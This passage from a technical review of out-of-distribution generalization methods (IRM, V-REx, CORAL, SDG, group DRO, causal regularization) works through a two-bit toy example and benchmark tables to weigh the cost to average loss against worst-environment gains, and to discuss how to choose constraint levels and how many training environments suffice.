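| Land use from satellite images | 31.0 / 33.9 / 32.8 | 55.0 / 56.0 / 58.3 |
| Product reviews | 52.9 / 53.7 / 53.8 | 55.1 / 56.6 / 57.3 |
| Python code | 65.9 / 68.3 / 67.9 | 70.6 / 75.4 / 75.4 |
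| Wealth from satellite images | 0.44 / 0.49 / 0.45 | 0.59 / 0.60 / 0.57 |

SDG improved CORAL on every dataset. CORAL alone beat ERM out of distribution only on wildlife photographs, while CORAL with SDG beat ERM on five datasets. The paper reports six, but ERM is 0.1 points ahead on product reviews in its results.

The results for molecules and Python code fit the argument about excess loss, since scores rose both in and out of distribution. The largest gain, on tissue slides, does not fit it. Accuracy at the new hospital rose by 15.7 points while in-distribution accuracy rose by 0.1, so nearly all of the improvement came from a smaller gap between the two. Scores on this dataset also vary by several points between runs.

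On molecules, CORAL with SDG still did worse than ERM out of distribution. Sener and Koltun suggest it had too little training, because they gave every method the same running time and SDG completes fewer epochs in that time. But CORAL with SDG scored slightly higher than ERM in distribution, which makes that explanation less likely.

SDG needs a separate gradient for each environment in a batch, while CORAL needs only one for the whole batch. An epoch took 1.6 to 4.6 times as long with SDG, increasing from 19 to 72 minutes on tissue slides and from 186 to 420 minutes on Python code. The extra time would be small for a method such as IRM, which already computes these gradients.

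On DomainBed, the team applied SDG to V-REx:

| Dataset | V-REx | V-REx with SDG | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.8% | 52.7% | 51.5% |
| Rotated MNIST | 97.9% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| VLCS | 78.3% | 78.9% | 77.5% |
| PACS | 84.9% | 86.4% | 85.5% |
| OfficeHome | 66.4% | 68.2% | 66.5% |
| Terra Incognita | 46.4% | 48.1% | 46.1% |
| DomainNet | 33.6% | 41.8% | 40.9% |
| Average | 65.6% | 67.7% | 66.6% |

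More than half of the average gain comes from DomainNet, where V-REx scored 7.3 points below ERM and SDG scored 0.9 points above it. On the other six datasets, the gain over V-REx averages 1.1 points. SDG is therefore most clearly useful when a penalty has damaged ordinary training. With CORAL, the DomainBed average rose from 67.5% to 68.2%.

### Where the reversal cannot help

In the original two-bit example, only one pair of weights minimises the average risk. The reversed problem therefore returns the ERM predictor, whose risk is 0.985 at β = 0.9, whatever the OOD term is. Requiring only a stationary point of the average risk gives the same result, because the ERM predictor is the only stationary point.

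With a tolerance of even 0.01 above the minimum average risk, minimising the V-REx term gives a ≈ 0.375 and b ≈ 0.451, and the risk at β = 0.9 falls to 0.778. A small move away from the ERM solution narrows the spread of the risks with little increase in the average risk, because the average rises with the square of the change in the weights, while the spread falls roughly in proportion to the change. But the predicted label still follows X2, and selecting X1 alone would require a tolerance of 0.157.

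Colored MNIST has the same conflict. The rise from 51.8% to 52.7% is an average over three choices of test environment. *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports ERM accuracies of 71.7%, 72.9% and, with the colours reversed, 10.0%, for an average of 51.5%. If V-REx also starts near 10% with the colours reversed, and SDG's whole gain comes from that environment, accuracy there is still only about 13%.

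Choosing models by their accuracy in the training environments makes this worse. IRM's accuracy on the reversed colours also stays near 10% when models are chosen this way, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reached 65.2% with IRM when they chose models using validation data from the test environment.

The reversal has a more basic problem when used with V-REx and IRMv1. For squared loss or cross-entropy, each training input has a single best prediction. Networks flexible enough to reach it for every input may differ internally, but they make the same predictions on the training distribution. They therefore have the same risk in each environment and the same V-REx and IRMv1 terms, so solving the reversed problem exactly gives no basis for choosing among them. The V-REx gains on DomainBed probably come from the path training takes, or from stopping before the average risk reaches its minimum. CORAL's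 penalty can still differ between these networks because it depends on their internal features.

### When average loss need not be sacrificed

Sener and Koltun accept that their reversal makes no sense if performance in seen environments inherently conflicts with performance in unseen ones. If the training data contain a strong nuisance signal, a model that ignores it cannot minimise the average risk. They argue that their benchmarks do not have this conflict because one model could do well in every environment.

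In the two-bit example, whether this condition holds depends on α. With α = 0.25, X2 adds information about the label that X1 lacks. With α = 0, X1 always equals the label, so a model that uses only X1 has zero average risk. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) call the invariant features *fully informative* in this second case. They argue that most datasets labelled by people fit this case, since someone who labels a photograph of a cow normally looks at the cow and not the grass.

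Predictors can still tie when the features are fully informative. If we count only classification errors, every predictor aX1 + bX2 with a greater than |b| is perfect when α = 0, and all of them satisfy the IRM constraint for that loss. They remain perfect as long as X2 is ±1. But if X2 can be −3 in a new environment, X1 + 0.5·X2 then has the wrong sign when X1 = 1, while X1 alone is still right.

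Ahuja and colleagues break such ties by minimising the entropy of the model's output, subject to a bound on average risk. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is. Here, a predictor that uses only X1 has two possible outputs, so its entropy is lower than that of a predictor that uses both features, which has four. The bound on risk rules out a predictor that uses only X2, which also has two possible outputs but makes mistakes. In practice, they penalise the variance of the output, which is easier to compute.

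On a synthetic task with fully informative features and three training environments, this method had an error rate of zero, compared with 42% for ERM and 45% for IRM. On a regression task where the spurious features added information, its squared error was 12.96, close to ERM's 13.36, while IRM's was 11.15. Using the out-of-distribution term as a tie-breaker therefore helped greatly on the first task, where it did not conflict with minimising the average loss, but had little effect on the second, where it did.

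Many image benchmarks seem to lack a conflict. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization*, argue that ERM is hard to beat on them because a single classifier can do well in all their environments. A single classifier can't do this when people label the same text differently. In one example, two of five annotators rated a sentence about old age "very positive", two "somewhat positive" and one "very negative". No predictor that sees only the sentence can match all five. Product reviews may raise the same difficulty, since two customers can write similar comments but give different ratings.

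Benchmarks may also make the condition look more common than it is. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many benchmarks contain no harmful shift in spurious correlations, so higher in-distribution accuracy usually comes with higher out-of-distribution accuracy. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that averaging over test examples can hide groups on which higher in-distribution accuracy comes with lower out-of-distribution accuracy. Teney, Oh and Lin (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this inverse relationship in several real datasets, where choosing models by in-distribution performance misses those that perform best out of distribution.

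Large networks offer some hope because many different models can fit the training data equally well. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that such models can differ considerably in the features they rely on, and *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) describes how they can perform alike in validation but differently in deployment. Some may rely little on spurious features. However, a model that fits a finite sample perfectly also fits its mistakes. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), once models had fitted the noise in a version of the satellite images with noisy labels, those with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse out of distribution. Stopping training early restored the usual positive relationship between the two accuracies.

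Even when an invariant model fits the training data perfectly, training may have no way to find it. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves this for certain linear problems with two training environments and far more dimensions than examples. In these problems, an invariant classifier can separate the training data, but so can many others, and the invariant one cannot be identified from the data. Any learning rule that separates the data by a margin has, with at least 99% probability, a worst-case error rate of 50% or more.

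Wald and colleagues ran simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other. IRMv1, V-REx and CORAL beat ERM in low dimensions, but their advantage shrank as the dimension grew and they fitted every training example. Wald and colleagues' own method trains one classifier per environment on half of the data, then uses the other half to choose two weights for combining the classifiers, subject to an invariance constraint. It learned robust classifiers in high dimensions without fitting the training data perfectly.

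## What is lost on average and gained in the worst environment

A bound on an OOD term raises the loss in environments the model has already seen, in exchange for a lower loss in some that it hasn't. In the two-bit example, we can calculate both changes at every constraint level. With α = 0.25 and training environments at β = 0.1 and 0.2, tightening the limit on the standard deviation of the training risks gives these solutions:

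| Limit on standard deviation | a | b | Average training risk | Risk at β = 0.9 | Accuracy, training / β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM has 0.051) | 0.291 | 0.598 | 0.218 | 0.985 | 85% / 10% |
| 0.04 | 0.356 | 0.487 | 0.224 | 0.824 | 85% / 10% |
| 0.03 | 0.410 | 0.377 | 0.240 | 0.690 | 75% / 75% |
| 0.02 | 0.456 | 0.259 | 0.270 | 0.570 | 75% / 75% |
| 0.01 | 0.488 | 0.132 | 0.314 | 0.464 | 75% / 75% |
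| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 75% / 75% |

The risk at β = 0.9 exceeds the average training risk by 15 times the standard deviation of the training risks, so reducing the standard deviation by 0.01 narrows that gap by 0.15. But each further reduction of 0.01 adds more to the average risk than the last, because the average risk grows with the square of the change in the weights. Reducing the standard deviation from 0.04 to 0.03 adds 0.016 to the average risk, while reducing it from 0.01 to zero adds 0.061.

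The multiplier on the standard deviation is the rate at which average training risk rises as the limit is tightened. It is 0 at the ERM solution, 3.6 at a limit of 0.02 and 7 at a limit of zero. If a new environment's q_e is k standard deviations below the training mean, tightening the limit lowers the risk there only while the multiplier is below k. An environment at β = 0.3 has k = 3, so its best limit is 0.024, where the multiplier reaches 3. Its risk at that limit is 0.328, compared with 0.371 for ERM and 0.375 for X1 alone. If β is 0.5 or more, k is at least 7 and it is best to drop X2 completely.

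Accuracy changes in a single step at a limit of 0.032, where the two weights are equal. Below that limit, the predicted label follows X1 instead of X2, which lowers training accuracy by ten percentage points and raises accuracy at β = 0.9 by 65. Tightening the limit further changes only the size of the predictions, so someone who needs only the label has no reason to do it.

If the new environment resembles the training ones, the constraint increases risk. At β = 0.15, using X1 alone gives a risk 72% higher than ERM's. A limit of 0.02 gives a higher risk than ERM when β is below about 0.23, and a limit of 0.01 does so when β is below about 0.27.

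The choice also depends on how likely a reversal is. Suppose the new environment has β = 0.9 with probability π and otherwise resembles the training data. Using X1 alone gives lower expected risk than ERM once π exceeds about 20%. But dropping X2 completely is the best choice of limit only if π is at least 47%, and at π = 10% the best limit is about 0.036. Minimising the worst case ignores these probabilities, so it can be very cautious when a reversal is possible but unlikely.

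### When the sacrifice is unavoidable

Dropping X2 raises the average risk because X2 contains information about the label that X1 lacks. With q̄ for the mean of q_e, the increase is

q̄²·(1 − p²)² / (2·(1 − p²·q̄²))

The gap between the best predictor that uses both features and the best one that uses X1 alone is 0.157 at α = 0.25, 0.046 at α = 0.1 and 0.015 at α = 0.05. No training method can avoid this gap, because each predictor is already the best possible for the features it uses. At α = 0 the gap is zero, because X1 then determines the label.

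A large network can seem to avoid losing average performance even when the features conflict, because many different networks fit a finite training set equally well. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* cites a result from Sagawa and colleagues on Waterbirds, where group DRO greatly improved accuracy on the rare groups while the network still classified every training image correctly. Training accuracy therefore could not show any such loss, and accuracy on new images from the training environments is a better test.

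If only the input distribution shifts and the model is flexible enough, IRM converges to the same predictor as ERM. If the model is too simple to predict well on all inputs, group DRO and V-REx can still improve its predictions on inputs that are rare in the pooled data, while making them worse on common ones.

The increase in average risk from a constraint is much easier to measure than the benefit, because measuring the increase requires only held-out data from the training environments, while the benefit depends on environments with no data.

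### Methods that set the compromise explicitly

Some methods for linear models let the user state how strong a shift to prepare for. Kania and Wit (2022), in *Causal Regularization*, assume that two environments differ only because something adds a random shift to the inputs in one of them. The shift is uncorrelated with the noise and does not act on the label directly. Let R_0 be the risk without the shift and R_A the risk with it. They minimise

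½·(R_A + R_0) + (λ/2)·(R_A − R_0)

With λ = 0, the method is ordinary least squares on the pooled data. As λ grows, the solution approaches the causal predictor if the shift affects the inputs in enough directions. Under these assumptions, R_A − R_0 is never negative, so the method doesn't need to square it or take its absolute value.

Setting the weight λ to 1 + 2τ makes the objective equal to the highest risk over all shifts up to 1 + τ times as strong as the observed one, where strength means the average squared size of the shift. For example, λ = 3 covers shifts up to twice as strong as the observed one.

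The earlier linear example shows the effect. Let Y = X1 + N_Y and X2 = Y + N_2, with X1 and both noise terms of variance 1, and let the shift add a further variance of 1 to X2 in the second environment. The best weight on X2 is then 2/(5 + λ), and the weight on X1 is whatever brings the total to 1. These are the mean squared errors:

| λ | Weight on X2 | Average training risk | Risk, shift twice as strong | Risk, shift ten times as strong |
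|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.600 | 0.840 | 2.120 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.656 | 0.750 | 1.250 |
| 19 | 0.083 | 0.851 | 0.861 | 0.917 |
| No upper limit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each finite λ above zero does best at the shift it was set for. The purely causal predictor is the safest choice against unlimited shifts, but it does worse than the predictor with λ = 19 even when the shift is ten times as strong as in training. As with the V-REx penalty, no finite λ removes X2 completely from the predictor.

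*Anchor regression*, an earlier method, needs a measured variable, called the anchor, that drives the shifts. It splits the prediction error into a part that a linear function of the anchor can explain and a remainder, then multiplies the squared size of the explained part by γ. At γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. Larger values protect against shifts up to γ times as strong as those the anchor produced in training. Kania and Wit's method needs only data from two environments, without the anchor.

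Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, compare anchor regression with DRIG (Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients), a related method that minimises the risk in a reference environment plus γ times the average excess risk in the others. With two equally weighted environments, this objective is the same as Kania and Wit's with λ = γ − 1. DRIG's guarantee also allows shifts in the label's noise, but it requires the reference environment to have the least noise in every direction.

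Yang and colleagues also propose a method for data from a single environment. They create synthetic environments by reweighting the examples according to the model's predictions, and penalise the model if its risk changes. On gene-perturbation data with several real environments, adding this penalty to DRIG gave the lowest worst-case error in most settings. With only one environment, identifying the causal predictor requires a further condition. In the two-bit example, the penalty could not separate X1 from X2, because a predictor that uses either feature alone has two possible outputs and, by symmetry, the same risk at both, so the reweighting does not change its risk.

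None of these worst-case guarantees covers the two-bit example, because its environments change how strongly X2 depends on the label instead of adding something to X2. The quantile method of Eastwood and colleagues needs no such linear model. Its user chooses the percentage of environments in which a bound on risk must hold. If we fit a normal distribution to the two training risks, using their mean and standard deviation, the predicted label follows X1 only if the percentage is above 97.7%. The method drops X2 completely only if it allows fewer than about one failure in 780 billion environments. A percentage is easy to interpret, but it describes real environments only if the fitted distribution does, and two training risks provide almost no evidence about the distribution's tail.

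### Comparisons on images and text

The early benchmark results gave little reason to accept a higher average loss. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* includes a DomainBed comparison on PACS, in which ERM reached 85.7%, IRM 84.4% and V-REx 85.8%. V-REx's lead was well within the variation between runs. Each score is an average over four unseen styles, so a gain in the worst style might not show.

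Two more recent comparisons report average and worst-group scores separately. Crasto and Rolf (2025), in *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, tested satellite images from two WILDS datasets, grouping land-use images by continent and wealth images by whether they showed an urban or a rural area. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, used a pretrained ResNet-50 on Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and Spawrious, a set of synthetic dog photographs whose backgrounds change between training and test. Each cell gives the average score, then the score of the worst group:

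| Dataset | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land use (FMoW), accuracy | 67.1 / 47.6 | 64.7 / 48.4 | 65.0 / 50.0 |
| Wealth (PovertyMap), correlation | 0.78 / 0.45 | 0.77 / 0.41 | 0.77 / 0.41 |
| Colored MNIST, accuracy | 33.0 / 25.1 | 65.1 / 64.6 | 66.1 / 63.8 |
| Waterbirds, accuracy | 62.9 / 23.7 | 89.2 / 84.4 | 90.5 / 86.0 |
| Spawrious, easy version, accuracy | 91.0 / 84.1 | 93.0 / 86.2 | – |
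| Spawrious, hard version, accuracy | 77.4 / 54.9 | 64.7 / 35.2 | – |

On the land-use images, Group DRO and IRM both did worse on average and better on the worst continent, as expected, but the gains were small. Group DRO lost 2.1 points on average and gained 2.4 on the worst continent. IRM lost 2.4 and gained 0.8, and its gain was smaller than the standard error. On the wealth images, both methods scored slightly lower on average and in the worst group. Neither comparison included V-REx.

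IRM's results on Spawrious are harder to explain. It gained about two points both on average and in the worst group in the easy version, but lost 13 points on average and 20 in the worst group in the hard one. The easy version links individual breeds with individual backgrounds, whereas the hard one links groups of breeds with groups of backgrounds, so the same penalty can evidently help with one pattern of spurious correlation and do serious damage with another.

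The large gains on Colored MNIST and Waterbirds call for some caution because Medina and colleagues drew ERM's training examples at random, but sampled environments evenly for IRM and groups evenly for group DRO. Balanced sampling alone could account for part of the difference. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds also varied by 21 points between runs. The team chose models by the mean of average and worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels that many practitioners don't have.

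Crasto and Rolf improved accuracy on the worst continent with a much smaller loss in average accuracy by giving the model each image's coordinates and training part of it to predict the region. Their best version reached 55.8% on the worst continent, 8.2 points above ERM, and lost 0.5 points on average. On photographs of plants and animals, another version raised average accuracy from 58.8% to 73.6% and worst-biome accuracy from 53.1% to 71.1%, while group DRO scored slightly lower than ERM on both.

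This works because the model no longer has to make the same prediction in every environment. In the two-bit example, a predictor fitted to β = 0.9 would give X2 a negative weight and have a risk of 0.161, less than half the risk of using X1 alone. Using such a predictor requires knowing which environment the data come from and what that environment is like. Coordinates help when the test regions also appear in the training data, as the continents do here, but they would help less in a region unlike any in the training data.

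There is less evidence for language models. In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023, on reasoning problems and tested it on four benchmarks. Averaged over the four, ERM scored 73.1% in distribution and 63.8% out of distribution. IRM raised these scores by 1.8 and 3.0 percentage points, and V-REx by 2.3 and 3.5. With either method, an epoch took about 60% longer than with ERM.

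Another experiment by Cheng and colleagues makes it doubtful that the penalties produced the gains. They had a larger model rewrite each problem for mathematics, medicine, law and science while keeping its logical structure. Averaging the gradients over the four versions, which amounts to ERM on the rewritten problems, gave 75.1%, 70.4% and 78.4% out of distribution on three of the benchmarks, while V-REx reached 69.8%, 64.9% and 73.1%. If V-REx also used the rewritten problems, the penalty made the model worse. Otherwise, the better data helped more than the penalty did.

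### What a benchmark can reveal

In these language-model results, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rose together, as Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues would expect of benchmarks with no harmful shift in spurious correlations. If this held across all models, the model with the best in-distribution accuracy would also have the best out-of-distribution accuracy, so there would be no reason to accept a higher average loss. A constraint could still raise the test score by reducing overfitting, but weight decay or more data might do the same.

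A benchmark of this kind can even rank models in the wrong order for the shift that matters. If the test environment in the two-bit example had β = 0.2, a model that followed X2 would be right 80% of the time and one that followed X1 would be right 75% of the time. The constraint would seem to lower accuracy by five points, although it raises it by 65 points at β = 0.9.

However, the pattern across existing models does not prove that every possible model must follow it. A fairer comparison would match models by in-distribution accuracy and test whether the constrained ones do better out of distribution. Cheng and colleagues' results come close to showing that they do not. V-REx narrowed the gap between the two accuracies by only about one point, but there are no ordinary models with the same in-distribution accuracy to compare it with.

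Colored MNIST can reveal a benefit because its designers reversed the correlation between colour and label in the test set. V-REx's large gain there shows that the method can work, but not that data from different hospitals or cameras often differ in this way. The most informative benchmark would contain a natural correlation that is strong in training and known to reverse in some test environments, and would score those environments separately.

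### Choosing a constraint level without test data

A user who knows nothing about the coming shift has no sound basis for choosing a level. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) analyse how much partial knowledge of the shift helps, comparing two methods for data from a single source. The first minimises the worst loss over all distributions within a distance r of the training data. The second, *robust satisficing*, starts from an acceptable loss τ and makes the loss rise as slowly as possible with distance from the training data.

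For the first method, they bound the excess loss in the new environment by

L·(distance from the new distribution to the nearest one covered) + (a penalty that grows with r) + (a remainder that doesn't depend on r)

where L limits how fast the loss can change. Increasing r shrinks the first term and raises the second. The bound for robust satisficing has a similar structure, with τ in place of r. If the size of the shift is known but not its direction, the first method has the advantage, because the size can be used directly as r. If the direction is known but the user badly underestimates the size, robust satisficing can do better. Li and colleagues tested this on inventory planning, where a firm may expect demand to rise without knowing by how much.

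For OOD terms, a user can set a budget for the average loss instead of choosing ε, as in the reversed problem with a tolerance. In the two-bit example, a budget of 0.25 gives a standard deviation of 0.026 and a risk of about 0.64 at β = 0.9. A hospital may find it easier to say how much accuracy it would give up on its current patients than to set a limit on the variance of risks. But the budget limits only the average loss and gives no assurance about the new environment.

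Leaving out one training environment and using it as a stand-in for the unseen one provides some evidence about the benefit. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) describes this as a natural and widely adopted approach. It needs at least three environments here, since V-REx has no differences to penalise with only one left. Suppose the two-bit example has a third training environment at β = 0.3. Each column gives the risk in the environment left out:

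| Method | β = 0.1 left out | β = 0.2 left out | β = 0.3 left out | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.204 | 0.264 | 0.371 | 0.280 |
| Limit of 0.024 | 0.230 | 0.315 | 0.328 | 0.291 |
| X1 alone | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

ERM has a lower average risk than both alternatives. Only leaving out β = 0.3 tests whether the model copes with a weaker correlation than it has seen. Leaving out β = 0.2 tests interpolation, and leaving out β = 0.1 rewards reliance on X2. Choosing by the worst of the three risks instead of the average would select the limit of 0.024, which better fits the aim of low OOD risk.

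Even then, the procedure prepares the model only for shifts about as large as those between the training environments. Training on all three with a limit of 0.024 gives a risk of 0.514 at β = 0.9, compared with 0.834 for ERM and 0.375 for X1 alone. The held-out environments give no reason to drop X2 completely, because X2 correlates positively with the label in all of them.

Kania and Wit prove that their λ can be chosen by cross-validation, but for a narrower purpose than balancing average and worst-case risk. Their criterion is the absolute difference between the two risks on held-out examples from the same two environments. With normally distributed data, the chosen model becomes as good on this criterion as the one an observer with full knowledge of both distributions would choose. The criterion doesn't include average risk, so with unlimited data it leads to the most stable predictor.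 A smaller λ scores better only because the most stable predictor is hard to estimate from a small sample. In their simulations with 250 or 1,000 examples per environment, intermediate values of λ did much better than the most stable predictor, even under shifts many times stronger than in training.

The environment left out must be separate from the training environments, whatever criterion a user chooses. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, out-of-distribution accuracy rose by about ten points when versions of the same problem appeared in both training and test data. Accuracy could be inflated in the same way if a patient was scanned at two hospitals and one scan was used for training and the other for testing.

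### How many environments and examples are enough

If the training and test environments come from the same pool, collecting more environments can replace extrapolation. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) study how many environments are needed to keep a classifier's error rate below a threshold τ in almost every environment. Their only assumption about how the environments are related is that some available model has an error rate below τ by a margin in all of them.

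ERM can fail at this task even with data from the whole pool. Suppose one model has an error rate of 0.3 in every environment, and another has no errors in half of them and an error rate of 0.5 in the rest. ERM chooses the second, because its average is 0.25. Dwork and colleagues therefore minimise the highest training error, as group DRO does. With n training environments, they prove that the share of new environments where the chosen model exceeds τ is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of the order of

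(d·log² n + log(1/δ)) / n

The number d, called the *domain shattering dimension*, is the size of the largest set of environments that the available models can split in every possible way. This means that for any subset, some model has an error rate below τ − α in every environment in the subset and above τ in the rest of the set. Here α is the margin, not the flip probability. Dwork and colleagues also prove that no method can do better in general, apart from the logarithmic factor.

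In the two-bit example, d is 2 for a threshold of 0.3 and a margin of 0.04. For β = 0.1 and 0.9, following X1 succeeds in both environments, following X2 succeeds only in the first, reversing X2 succeeds only in the second, and reversing X1 fails in both. No three environments allow every combination of success and failure, because the error rate of any classifier is linear in β, so a classifier that succeeds at two values of β cannot fail between them.

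When d is small, relatively few environments are enough, but they must come from the same pool as the test environments. If 5% of hospitals have a reversed correlation, a random sample needs 59 hospitals for a 95% chance of including at least one. Once the sample includes a hospital with β = 0.9, group DRO drops X2 without any IRM or V-REx term. A sample of two or three hospitals will usually miss the reversal, and then only extrapolation or outside knowledge can reveal the risk.

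Each environment also needs enough examples. For Dwork and colleagues' guarantee, the number grows with the VC dimension of the model class and with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error in each estimated error rate. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, proposes that with E environments, the number of examples in each should be at least

χ/(2·ε²·E) + κ·d_VC/(ε·m)

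Here ε is the target average excess loss, d_VC is the VC dimension, χ depends on the largest possible loss and the allowed probability of failure, m measures how clear-cut the labels are, and κ is treated as a constant. The first term falls as the number of environments grows, but the second does not, so the formula sets a minimum for each environment.

This formula may not hold in general. Zheng allows each environment to have its own best classifier, but the proof works only if one classifier is best in all of them. If one hospital's labels are the reverse of another's, any single model is wrong half the time on average, yet the bound on its excess loss falls to zero as the data grow. If one classifier is best everywhere, the minimum is unnecessary for ERM, because one example from each of a very large number of environments would be as useful as an ordinary sample from the pooled data.

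A minimum makes more sense for methods that compare environments, because they have to estimate each environment's risk. For the predictor that uses only X1 in the two-bit example, half the difference between the two estimated risks has a standard error of about 0.003 with 10,000 examples from each training environment. Extrapolating to β = 0.9 multiplies this error by 15, to 0.046. If the training environments had β = 0.14 and 0.16, the factor would be 75 and the error 0.23, which is larger than the whole increase in average risk from dropping X2. Reducing the error to 0.046 would then take 25 times as many examples.

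*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) also found in a simulation that different environments help more than extra data alone. As the training set grew from one environment to five, a method that looks for invariant features improved by more than the larger sample could explain. A regression that pooled the data and ignored the environments improved little.
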